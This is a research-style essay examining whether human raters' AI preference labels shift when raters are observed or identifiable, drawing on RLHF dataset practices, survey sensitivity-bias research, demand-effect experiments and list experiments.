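# Does being observed or identifiable change the labels human raters give AI systems?

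## What is an AI preference label, and who can see the person who gives it?

A preference label records which of two or more AI outputs a person judged better. Companies that build chatbots buy these labels in bulk. They use them to compare finished models and to train models toward answers that people are likely to prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The person who gives a label is called a rater and may be a paid worker, a subject expert or a volunteer.

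AI models can also compare answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in September 2026, puts the cost of one human label at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for an AI model's judgement. Developers still treat human data as an advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but carry little bias, while AI labels are consistent but share systematic faults. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias, so it matters whether raters as a group lean one way because an employer, a client, a colleague or the public can see what they chose. Much of the relevant evidence comes from survey researchers, who have worried about a similar problem since the 1950s.

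### From the rater's screen to a score

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA built an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. For each comparison, three to five raters independently read a conversation and two candidate replies, each from a different model. Each rater picks a score from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and writes a reason of 10 to 50 words. The scale has no zero, but a rater may declare that neither reply is valid.

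NVIDIA's team then cleaned the ratings, first removing every item that any rater had marked as having no valid reply. For each remaining item, they kept the three scores closest to each other, discarded the item if those scores were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average. If four raters gave 2, 2, 1 and −2, for example, the −2 would be dropped and the item recorded as a 2. This is sensible if the fourth rater misread the replies, but if the other three chose what they thought the vendor wanted, the team would be discarding the only candid answer. Nothing indicates that this happened at NVIDIA, but the high agreement that Wang and colleagues report (0.89, where 1 is perfect) doesn't rule it out, because raters who all lean the same way also agree.

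The cleaned labels train a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it puts out one number for each answer. The usual version rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model so that the answers raters chose get higher scores than the answers they rejected. At this stage, many pipelines use only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early RLHF work collected labels on an eight-point scale and then reduced each to a win or loss. With labels reduced this way, being observed would change what the model learns from a comparison only if it made the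 rater switch answers, which would reverse the label. Softening "much better" to "slightly better" would have no effect.

In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A rater's choice can therefore affect replies to questions that no rater saw. Evaluation scores depend more directly on raters' choices. On the public site Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Arena ranks the models from these votes without using a reward model, so a bias among voters directly affects the ranking.

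Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which considers raters distressed by bad working conditions. If a fifth of the labels come from people who have become 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall rate of choosing it rises by three percentage points at any sample size. Their paper offers a hypothesis and no evidence that such a shift has reached a real model. But the same arithmetic applies to anything that pushes many raters in the same direction, as a wish to satisfy the same employer would.

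### Who can connect a label to a person

A label is anonymous if nobody can link it to the rater. It is confidential if a trusted party can make the link but keeps it from others, and identifiable if someone who matters to the rater can make it. The same label may fit all three descriptions, depending on who is looking. A vendor may know who gave it, the AI company may see only an ID number, and a stranger who downloads the dataset may be unable to find out.

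The platform or vendor nearly always knows who the raters are, if only because it has to pay them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces *Community Alignment*, a dataset of some 233,000 comparisons. Its raters earned $28 to $90 an hour through a labelling platform, depending on their country and education. The companies Scale AI and Translated recruited and managed more than 6,400 raters for NVIDIA's dataset. Wang and colleagues credit part of its quality to removing under-performing raters, which requires linking labels to the people who gave them. Auditors can also see raters' work. The *Community Alignment* team set attention tests and had people check the raters' written explanations.

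The client can also deal with raters more directly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosopher's survey of labelling practice, describes how OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers compared applicants' judgements with their own, used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Anyone in such a room can see who finds a case hard and how the client replies, so raters can observe each other too, at least on the cases that someone raises. In its 2022 project, Anthropic also kept a channel for hard cases, but it did not filter raters by agreement and banned only a few for very poor work.

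Readers of a released dataset are the most distant audience, but they may still be able to identify raters. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, gives each worker a 14-character ID. Researchers often treat this ID as a pseudonym, and some have printed workers' IDs in papers. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) explains that a web search for the ID could lead to a worker's product reviews, and through them to a name, because Amazon used the same ID for the worker's account elsewhere on its sites. Demographic details can also identify raters, even if the ID is removed. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, cite an estimate that postal code, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of Americans, and *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) warns dataset makers that publishing such details can expose raters by accident.

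Newer datasets make the problem worse because they keep each rater's labels together. Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data pooled the work of 115 raters. *Community Alignment* separates the choices of 3,603 people, with a median of 67 comparisons each and written explanations for 44% of all comparisons. Researchers want this structure because it shows how people differ, but it also lets a model predict how a particular person would rate something new. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) flags this as a privacy concern on sensitive tasks, and *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) raises a similar concern about what preference labels reveal about the people who give them.

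According to *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), people who commission work on Mechanical Turk commonly remove worker IDs before analysing the data. This protects raters from being identified by later readers, but because it happens after raters answer, it can affect their answers only if they already knew about it and believed it would happen. Removing the IDs also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether individual raters changed their behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that rater IDs are not reliably available in RLHF data, and that direct records of working conditions are usually not available at all.

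Being identifiable is also different from being watched. Watching happens during the work, as when a supervisor stands behind a rater or a program records the screen. A name on a label allows someone to hold the rater to it later. Either can happen without the other. Software might log only that a rater is active and never what the rater chose, while a signed label might sit in a file that nobody opens during the shift. The two may also have different effects. Watching plausibly affects mostly effort, such as whether the rater reads both answers to the end, whereas a signature affects which verdict the rater is willing to be held to. A study that introduces both together cannot show which of them changed the labels.

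### Sensitivity bias and the conditions for it

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) defines the error at issue for a survey question about a trait that each person either has or lacks. Sensitivity bias is the share of people who report the trait minus the share who have it, counting only the part of the gap that arises because the question is sensitive. A positive number means over-reporting. In the first US National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. Some of those eleven points may come from faulty memory or from who agreed to take part, and neither is sensitivity bias. Similarly, a rater who skims two long answers and picks one at random produces a bad label, but not out of fear of judgement.

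For preference labels, the "trait" is preferring a particular answer. If 50% of raters truly prefer the cautious answer but 60% of the labels favour it, the bias is +10 percentage points, provided the gap arose because the choice is sensitive. In this example, one in five of the raters who preferred the other answer switched. If 90% had preferred the cautious answer to begin with, the same rate of switching would add only two points, because fewer raters would be left to switch. Contested items therefore leave more room for the bias than items on which most raters already prefer the cautious answer.

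Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity bias arises for a given person if and only if four things hold:

1. The person has a referent in mind, meaning someone whose judgement of the answer matters. It may be a person, an organisation or the respondent's own self.
2. The person believes that the referent can infer the answer, exactly or approximately.
3. The person has a belief about which answer the referent prefers.
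4. The person expects a cost, to themself or to others, for failing to give that answer.

All four conditions concern what the respondent believes. If raters distrust a promise of confidentiality, the second condition still holds. A client with no preference can still bias the labels if raters imagine that it has one. In a case from Russia that Blair and colleagues cite, the referent that respondents feared was their employer, which is closer to a rater's situation than the door-to-door interviewer in much of the older literature. The four conditions do not indicate how large the bias will be. In Blair and colleagues' review of list experiments, a survey method that hides individual answers inside a count, the bias was typically under ten points.

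Bursztyn and colleagues sort the reasons for misreporting into three kinds. Material reasons include avoiding punishment or lost income, hoping for future benefits, and wanting to stay on good terms with the researcher. The other two are social image, the wish to look good to others, and self-image, the wish to look good to oneself. Anonymity doesn't remove concerns about self-image, because respondents still know their own answers. In their account, a respondent weighs the consequences of breaking a perceived norm against the discomfort of misreporting. For most comparisons between two chatbot replies, that discomfort is presumably slight, so slight pressure could change the choice. It is equally possible that raters see nothing at stake and never think about an audience.

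### A blunt answer and a cautious one

Suppose a user asks whether a wealth tax is a good idea. One reply says no and gives reasons, while the other sets out both sides and declines to judge. A rater privately thinks the blunt reply is better because it answers the question. The table below illustrates how the four conditions and three motives might apply, and its entries are guesses about this one imaginary rater.

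| Referent | Can it link the label to the rater? | Answer the rater thinks it prefers | Expected cost of the other answer | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's auditor | Yes, through the work account | Cautious, if the guidelines stress neutrality | Fewer tasks or removal from the project | Material cost |
| AI company | Perhaps, through the vendor | Cautious, to avoid a scandal | Rejected work | Material cost |
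| Fellow raters | Only if the item comes up for discussion | Depends on the group's politics | Embarrassment | Social image |
| Reader of the released data | Unlikely, but possible with enough detail | Unknown | Public criticism | Social image |
| The rater | Always | Whichever seems fair-minded | Discomfort | Self-image |

Pressures from different audiences can conflict. A team of raters who share a strong view on taxation might press a rater to prefer the blunt reply, while the vendor presses for the cautious one. An audience should exert no pressure if the rater has no idea what it wants, as with the unknown reader of the dataset, because the third condition is not met. Detailed guidelines and agreement scores make the employer's wishes clearer, so the third condition is more likely to be met even when nobody intends to pressure the rater.

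The organisation that manages the raters may influence their labels. In NVIDIA's data, scores on the items Scale AI handled clustered near −2 and 2, while scores from Translated clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger verdicts. They also suggest that Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier, with replies closer in quality. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither involves identifiability itself.

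The example also assumes that the rater has a private view that the label could differ from. Blair and colleagues say that their definition requires a single true value for each person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give reason to doubt that raters always have such a value. They searched PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with AI models, for cases where the same person had scored nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 one time and 54 another. Another rater scored a routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100.

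When raters have no settled preference, "true share" has no clear meaning. Researchers can still test whether raters choose the cautious reply more often when identifiable than when anonymous, and call the difference an effect of identifiability without claiming that either set of answers is the truth. These raters may even be the easiest to influence, because someone who could score a reply at 54 or 87 has little reason not to give the verdict the employer seems to favour.

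### When following the employer is the job

If the rater switches to the cautious reply because the company would want it, whether the label is wrong depends on what the company hired the rater to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under *evidence*, they supply independent information about facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have some right to settle how the system behaves because they represent the wider population, much as a randomly chosen legislature would.

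Under extension, a rater is right to switch from their own view to the designers', because the designers' view is the benchmark for a good label. The InstructGPT team wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". A rater on that project who followed a private taste for bluntness against the researchers' wishes would have been making a mistake, and an observer who discouraged it would have improved the data. There would still be sensitivity bias in the sense of Blair and colleagues, since the label would differ from the rater's private view. But fear is an unreliable guide to what designers want, because a rater worried about losing work may choose evasive replies that the designers would find useless.

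This switch to the company's presumed opinion makes labels less useful as evidence. If the company wants to know which reply people find more helpful, or whether a community would find an answer offensive, it learns nothing new from a rater who repeats its own presumed opinion. Worse, it may mistake the result for outside confirmation. The switch is more damaging when labels are meant to carry authority, because the raters' authority comes from their independence. Coyne answers the objection that employees cannot hold authority over their employer by pointing to governments, which create agencies to decide matters independently. On this view, an AI company could do the same if it leaves raters alone once the process is running. That is hard to reconcile with a vendor scoring each named rater on agreement with the client.

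Coyne recommends extension for questions of style, where designers are free to follow their own taste, and authority for political controversy. If that is right, deferring to the employer does the most harm on questions like the wealth-tax one, where raters also have an obvious reason to defer. The recommendation is open to dispute, because a company is responsible for its chatbot's answers about politics, and Coyne accepts that keeping responsibility with the developer is a reason to favour extension.

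In practice, raters often cannot tell which role they have. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". These criteria could refer to company policy, the rater's own sense of the words, or community standards. Coyne suspects that such instructions yield a mixture of all three and may partly explain why raters often disagree. Lambert also lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values.

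## Do people answer surveys differently when they can be identified?

Researchers can check some survey answers against other evidence. Tax records can reveal who underpaid, electoral registers list who voted, and a blood test can detect smoking. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that made such checks. They compared the false negative rate (the share of people who did something but deny it) with the false positive rate (the share who did not do it but say they did) in the studies that report both.

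| Behaviour | Did it but denied it | Did not do it but claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| Business tax evasion, Uganda | 85% | 5% |
| Smoking, female soldiers | 33% | 2% |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 18% | 1% |
| Covid vaccination, Québec | 2% | 8% |
| Voting, Norway 1969–2021 | 1% | 26% |
| Voting, UK 2017 | 2% | 27% |

In the Ugandan study, 43% of firms had evaded tax but only 9% admitted it. Carelessness would not produce this pattern, because evaders and honest taxpayers would misread the question or tick the wrong box at similar rates. Forgetting might explain why people leave out things they did, but then voters should forget voting too, and almost all of them report that they voted. So do about a quarter of non-voters. People err toward the more respectable answer, as one would expect if they adjust their answers to look good or stay out of trouble. Memory may still play a part, since a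 regular voter could easily misremember the one election they missed.

In some cases, people misreport in both directions. One study compared what people said they would do with money they received by mistake and what they actually did with it. Of those who kept the money, 63% said they would return it, but 30% of those who returned it said they would not. The wrong answers reflect both a wish to look honest and a lot of ordinary error. A rater choosing between two similar replies may be closer to this case than to the tax evader, who knows the answer and hides it.

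Survey data can also be accurate overall even when many people with something to hide misreport. In the Norwegian election surveys, 96% of answers matched the register, because most people had voted and had no reason to lie. In their review *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007), Tourangeau and Yan similarly conclude that misreporting is common but depends on whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report and on how the survey is designed. They say respondents edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties. Comparing answers with records cannot separate these motives, so researchers have also tried changing who hears the answer.

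### Taking the interviewer away

Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to answer questions about their studies by phone with a human interviewer, by phone with an automated system, or on the web. The researchers checked the answers, which covered both flattering and unflattering facts, against university records. Graduates on the web reported more sensitive information, and did so more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. Results for the automated phone system fell in between, although it, like the web survey, involved no human interviewer.

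In an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections, Bursztyn and colleagues report that 4.2% of respondents assigned to a phone interview wrongly claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those assigned to a web form. In both groups, 0.3% wrongly claimed not to have voted. The interviewer therefore added 1.4 percentage points of error, all toward the more respectable answer, but most of the overclaiming also occurred on the web form.

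Effects can be larger for more private matters. Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, lists studies that compare answers given to an interviewer with answers respondents entered themselves. Reports of ever having used cocaine were 1.81 times as common when respondents typed their answers into a computer, and reports of marijuana use were 1.48 times as common. Reports of ever having smoked 100 cigarettes were only 1.08 times as common by text message as by phone. When few people admit to something, a large ratio can be a modest change in percentage points. For example, if 5% told an interviewer they had used cocaine, a ratio of 1.81 would mean 9% reported it by computer.

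All of these experiments removed the listener without making respondents anonymous. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau checked graduates' answers by matching them to university records, so the graduates were identifiable on the web as well as on the phone. A web form may do little to reassure someone who fears an institution more than an interviewer's disapproval. One study in Bursztyn and colleagues' collection questioned people known to have committed social security fraud, and 25% admitted it face to face, compared with 19% on a computer. The samples were small (99 and 47 people), so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that removing the interviewer made people more likely to admit fraud. These respondents had reason to fear losing money or being prosecuted with or without an interviewer present.

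### Opinions are harder to check

Most of this evidence concerns facts about the respondent, whereas a rater gives an opinion about something else. Surveys on racial stereotypes are closer to rating because they ask people to judge others. Stark, van Maaren and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Social Desirability Pressures on Whites’ Endorsement of Racial Stereotypes*, analysed the answers of 1,009 White Americans interviewed before and after the 2008 presidential election. In the first interview, respondents heard the questions through headphones and typed their answers into the interviewer's laptop. In the second, they answered the same questions aloud.

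When answering privately, 49.3% rated White people as more hardworking than Black people, compared with 45.0% when answering aloud. For intelligence, the figures were 44.0% and 39.7%. Stark and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that these shifts of about four points come from people hiding prejudice from the interviewer. The share who rated White people as *less* hardworking than Black people also rose in private, from 3.2% to 8.5%. The private answers were no better at predicting related attitudes, such as feelings about a Black president, and were sometimes worse. One explanation they consider is that people answer less carefully when nobody is watching.

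The timing is a more serious problem, because everyone answered privately before the election and aloud after it. Any change in opinion between the two would look like an effect of privacy. Stark and colleagues checked this with a separate online survey of 12,871 White Americans who answered privately both times. The share who rated White people as more hardworking fell by 3.4 points over roughly the same period, and the share who rated them as more intelligent fell by 1.8. Subtracting these falls would leave an effect of about one point for hard work and two for intelligence. This calculation is rough because the two surveys used different rating scales, but it suggests that privacy mattered little here.

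Many respondents also changed their answers between the two interviews for no obvious reason. In the second interview, 37% rated Black people as more hardworking than they had in the first, and 22% rated them as less hardworking. An effect of a few points is hard to detect when answers vary this much. The same problem would arise with raters who score the same reply differently on different days.

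Other opinion surveys have found larger gaps. ICMA's *Social desirability bias and mode effect* describes a Pew Research Center comparison of phone and web surveys. The share of people who were satisfied with their family life was 18 points higher by phone, and the share who thought that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination was 14 points higher. The discrimination question is about society, so respondents' embarrassment about their own conduct cannot explain that gap. They may have wanted the interviewer to see them as sympathetic, although hearing answer options instead of reading them can also change which one people choose.

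Survey answers can depend even more on who is listening than on whether anyone is. In a 1971 Detroit survey that Stark and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned White respondents to a Black or a White interviewer. Among those with a Black interviewer, 72% said they would not mind a relative marrying a Black person, compared with 26% of those with a White interviewer. Stark and colleagues point out that respondents may have assumed White interviewers disapproved of such marriages. If so, both groups may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear, and the answers given to White interviewers were not necessarily honest. Online surveys may weaken this effect. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) cites work in which changing the apparent race and gender of the researcher on an online consent form made no discernible difference to experimental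 results.

### Promises of privacy and notices about sharing

Researchers can also keep the method of asking the same and tell respondents who will see their answers. Bursztyn and colleagues consider the evidence on promises of anonymity limited. People appear more willing to admit drug use or tax evasion when promised anonymity, but an experiment that varied whether the experimenter could connect participants to their decisions in money-sharing games found no significant effect. Researchers can promise anonymity without providing it, so respondents may not believe them, and stressing anonymity too much can suggest that there is something to worry about.

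A notice that the data will be published might cause the same worry, which Bursztyn and colleagues accept could be rational. The worry might lead some people to skip a question or decline to take part. The notice is less likely to push opinions in a particular direction, because respondents don't know who will read their answers. A notice that the respondent's employer will see the answers is more likely to do that, because most employees have some idea of what their employer wants.

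### Guessing what the researcher wants

People may also change their answers to be helpful. A demand effect occurs when participants guess what a researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. This could happen to a rater who wants to do a good job for a client, even if they aren't worried about being identified.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, describe such a participant with a simple formula:

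U(*a*) = *v*(*a*) + *a* × φ × E[*h*].

Here *a* is the action, such as how much money to give away, and *v*(*a*) is its value to the participant apart from any wish to please the researcher. φ is the strength of that wish. E[*h*] is the participant's belief about what the researcher wants, from −1 (certain the researcher wants less) to 1 (certain the researcher wants more). Because φ and E[*h*] are multiplied, the effect disappears if the participant does not care or has no idea what the researcher wants. The participant may care for any reason, such as kindness, conformity, a misguided attempt to help science, or hope of a reward.

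De Quidt and colleagues measured the effect by deliberately creating it in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. The experiments covered eleven standard tasks in which people shared money, took risks or pressed keys for pay. In the weak version, the researchers told some participants that they expected people who saw the instructions to do more than normal, and told others that they expected less. In the strong version, they told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than normal.

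The weak hints produced an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations between the two groups, and in most tasks the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The strong requests produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06. On a choice that splits people evenly between two options, these would be gaps of about 6 and 30 percentage points. Both averages compare people pushed in opposite directions, so the shift from normal behaviour would be smaller, perhaps around half as large.

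In a further experiment, each participant did a task once normally and once after a strong request. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change, and 5% moved in the opposite direction. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that, in the key-pressing task, the wish to please affected effort about as much as a 20% rise in the piece rate.

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand effects could distort political survey experiments. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, respondents read a news article about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, with or without an emphasis on free speech, and then said how willing they were to allow it. Across the experiments, revealing the hypothesis made no detectable difference to the measured effects. Paying respondents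 to confirm the hypothesis sometimes worked, but made no detectable difference on average.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The information that Mummolo and Peterson gave resembles the weak hints, which had little effect in either study. Their respondents also had a harder task. They saw only one version of an article and had to work out which answer would help create a difference from people who saw the other version, whereas participants who were told that giving more would be a favour only had to give more.

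The two studies also measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues measured how far people's behaviour moved, while Mummolo and Peterson measured whether the *difference* between two groups changed. Suppose that 40% of one group and 50% of another would normally support the rally, and that a wish to please adds ten points to both. The difference is still ten points, so an experimenter comparing the groups would get the same result. But an AI developer trains a model on the answers themselves, which have shifted in both groups.

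Another possible explanation for Mummolo and Peterson's result is that many respondents never took in what the researchers told them. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes this idea to Gaurav Sood, one of Stark's co-authors. Inattention may well have weakened the effect, but it cannot fully explain the result, because de Quidt and colleagues recruited most of their participants from the same marketplace, Mechanical Turk, and found clear responses to a direct request. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the more recent evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that demand effects are likely to have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to address them.

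### From survey respondents to raters

Good experimental design includes hiding what the researcher hopes to find, but labelling projects often reveal what the client wants because raters need guidelines. Raters learn more about the client's wishes from a guideline requiring balance on political questions than participants learned from the weak hints, and the guideline may carry more authority than a request for a favour. As with the InstructGPT raters, the client may intend this influence. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth note that when an experimenter stands in for a real employer, the response to the employer's perceived wishes may be part of what the researcher wants to study.

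The same formula can describe a rater choosing between a cautious reply and a blunt one. Let *a* be 1 for the cautious reply and 0 for the blunt one. The rater then picks the cautious reply if

*v*(1) − *v*(0) + φ × E[*h*] > 0.

A mild wish to please the client could change the rater's choice if the two replies seem almost equal, but not if the rater thinks the blunt reply is much better. On this account, being identifiable would matter to the extent that it makes the rater care more about pleasing the client, which raises φ. *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007) offers a similar hypothesis, that bias in racial attitude surveys requires all three of a strong desire for approval, a lack of privacy and a clear idea of the approved answer.

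Being identifiable probably affects raters less than it affects people asked about drugs or tax. Choosing between two replies about a wealth tax hints at the rater's politics at most, and choosing between two recipes or two pieces of code reveals almost nothing embarrassing. Raters also usually work alone at a screen, so they already have the privacy that web surveys provide. The gap between phone and web answers is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a company stopped linking labels to names.

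On the other hand, raters' pay may give them more reason to adjust their answers, since an unpopular answer could lose them future work, while survey respondents rarely lose anything. Some of the demand experiments come closer to the raters' situation because workers on Mechanical Turk need a high approval rate to qualify for many tasks. Mummolo and Peterson chose these workers partly for this reason, expecting them to be especially attentive to what researchers wanted, and still found little effect. But the workers were answering a one-off survey, and nobody was scoring them on whether they agreed with the researcher. A rater on a long project may receive corrections for weeks and gradually learn what the client prefers, so a short experiment could understate the effect. A wish to please could also improve the labels if the client convinces raters that it wants candid disagreement.

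## What do list experiments show about the answers people hide?

Even when no interviewer is listening, a survey usually records each person's answers, which someone could read later. In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones, so the survey has no record of their answer to any one statement. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in a 1984 dissertation, and researchers have since used it to study drug use, racism, vote buying and support for dictators. They often ask the sensitive question directly as well. The difference between the two results is an estimate of sensitivity bias. This makes list experiments useful for studying opinions, which researchers cannot check against records.

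### How the method works

Blair and colleagues explain the method with a survey that the political scientist Eric Kramon used to study vote buying in Kenya's 2007 election. Interviewers read each respondent one of three lists, chosen at random. One of the four items on the control list was that politicians had put up posters in the area. The other three were that the respondent had read a newspaper almost daily to follow the campaign, met a politician to discuss the politician's candidacy, and discussed the campaign with a traditional leader. The second list added a fifth item, receiving money from a party or politician. The third list's fifth item was instead voting for a party or politician because of such money. The table shows how many people reported each number of items.

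| List | One item | Two items | Three items | Four items | Five items | Mean count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | – | 1.730 |
| With "received money" | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 1.934 |
| With "influenced by money" | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 1.965 |

Because chance decided who heard which list, the four ordinary items should add about the same amount to each mean. Each person who took money adds one more to their own count, so the mean rises by the share of people who took money:

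estimated share = mean count with the sensitive item − mean count without it.

For receiving money, this gives 1.934 − 1.730 = 0.204, or about 20%. For being influenced by the money, it gives 1.965 − 1.730 = 0.235, or about 23%. The true share of people influenced by the money can't be larger than the share who received it, but each estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so chance can easily explain the difference.

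The survey also asked both questions directly. About as many people said they had received money as the list suggested, but far fewer than it suggested said the money had influenced their vote. In *Electoral Clientelism in Kenya*, Kramon reports that handouts ranged from 1 to 20 US dollars and reached about a fifth of the people surveyed, so taking one was not unusual. Kenyans apparently did not mind admitting that they took the money, but they hid its influence on their vote. A rater might likewise admit to choosing the cautious reply, but not to choosing it because the client would like it.

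These estimates depend on two assumptions, called "no liars" and "no design effects" in Blair, Coppock and Moor's *Supplementary Materials*. "No liars" means that people count the sensitive item truthfully. This assumption can fail when the list no longer hides their answer. The twenty Kenyans who answered "five" revealed that the sensitive item applied to them, and others may have said "four" to avoid this. Researchers reduce the risk by including items that rarely apply to the same person. List experiments also miss any bias that comes from self-image, because hiding people's answers doesn't help if they won't admit something to themselves.

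The second assumption is that adding the sensitive item does not change how people count the others. That count might change if people judge the items relative to each other, or if a longer list is harder to add up. Researchers cannot observe either failure in any one person, because each person reports only a total.

### Why list experiments need so many people

The ordinary items protect respondents by adding noise to their answers. Blair and colleagues work out how much. If half of *N* people see each list, the variance of the estimate is

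[π(1 − π) + 4*V* + 4*C*] / (*N* − 1).

Here π is the true share with the sensitive trait, *V* is the variance of the count of ordinary items, and *C* is the covariance between that count and the trait. In past experiments, *V* averaged 0.75 and *C* averaged 0.025. With a true share of 50%, the bracket comes to 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35. The variance of the ordinary items contributes almost nine-tenths of this. With 2,000 people, the standard error is 4.09 percentage points, compared with 1.10 for a direct question with a ten-point bias. The list estimate therefore has about 14 times the variance, and a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

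A direct question can come closer to the truth than a list experiment because its answers, even if biased, are less noisy. According to *Errata*, a note that corrects numbers in Blair and colleagues' article, a list experiment with 1,000 people is the better choice only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points, or 3.9 points with 2,000 people. Showing that a bias exists takes even more people. With 1,000 people, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the bias only if it exceeds 16 points. Of the 264 experiments that Blair and colleagues analysed, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

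Researchers can halve the variance by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive item to one of them at random, but the method is still hard to use with a typical labelling workforce. If all of NVIDIA's roughly 6,400 raters had taken part in a standard list experiment, the margin of error would have been about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points.

### Which answers people hide

Pooling many small experiments makes the average more precise. Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted through 2017, published or not, and found 487. They analysed the 264 that included a direct question and a prediction about which way people would misreport. For each, they subtracted the list estimate from the direct estimate, so a positive number again means over-reporting. The table gives the averages with the corrections from *Errata*.

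| Topic | Experiments | Average bias (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14.2 | +7 to +21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Vote buying | 19 | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 |
| Voting in an election | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +3.8 | −2.4 to +9.5 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Hostility to gay people | 16 | −1.0 | −8 to +6 |

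The largest bias is in answers about governments that can imprison their critics. Answers about prejudice, which might embarrass a respondent but rarely lead to punishment, show no clear bias, and the average for racial prejudice is even in the opposite direction from the one expected. This surprised Blair and colleagues. The pattern suggests that people adjust their answers more when someone powerful could punish them than when they might merely look bad.

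The other topics are harder to classify. Vote buying is illegal in most countries, but Blair and colleagues also cite researchers who think voters hide it because it makes them look poor or dishonest. In the Kenyan survey, people who feared the law would have had reason to hide the payment as well as its influence, so embarrassment seems the better explanation. Failing to vote normally carries no penalty except shame, yet the estimate for voting is almost as large as the one for vote buying. Its interval just includes zero, however.

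List experiments may also make fear of punishment look like a stronger reason than embarrassment for hiding answers. Hiding an answer from the police removes most of the danger, but hiding it from an interviewer removes only part of the embarrassment, because respondents still have to admit the answer to themselves. Blair and colleagues also found that the topic was closely tied to whether researchers asked in person, by phone or online, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

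The bias also varies widely within a topic, which the averages don't show. Blair and colleagues estimate that the middle half of the true biases in support for authoritarian regimes falls between 4.5 and 23.9 points, and one Russian experiment estimated a bias of 43 points. This may be partly because respondents have different beliefs about who is asking. Interviewers for Afrobarometer, a series of surveys across Africa, end by asking who the respondent thinks sent them. Some people name the government, while others name a research institution, a party or a private company. The share naming the government varies widely between countries.

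Losing work is a much milder punishment than prison, but someone with power over raters can still impose it. The near-zero results for prejudice therefore give little reassurance that raters answer honestly when they can be identified.

### Online workers' motives and prejudices

Two list experiments studied workers on Mechanical Turk, who more closely resemble the people who rate AI systems. Antin and Shaw (2012), in *Social desirability bias and self-reports of motivation*, asked workers in the United States and India about four reasons for doing the work: money, fun, killing time and a sense of purpose. When asked directly, American workers over-reported all four, money most of all. Indian workers greatly over-reported a sense of purpose but under-reported fun and killing time.

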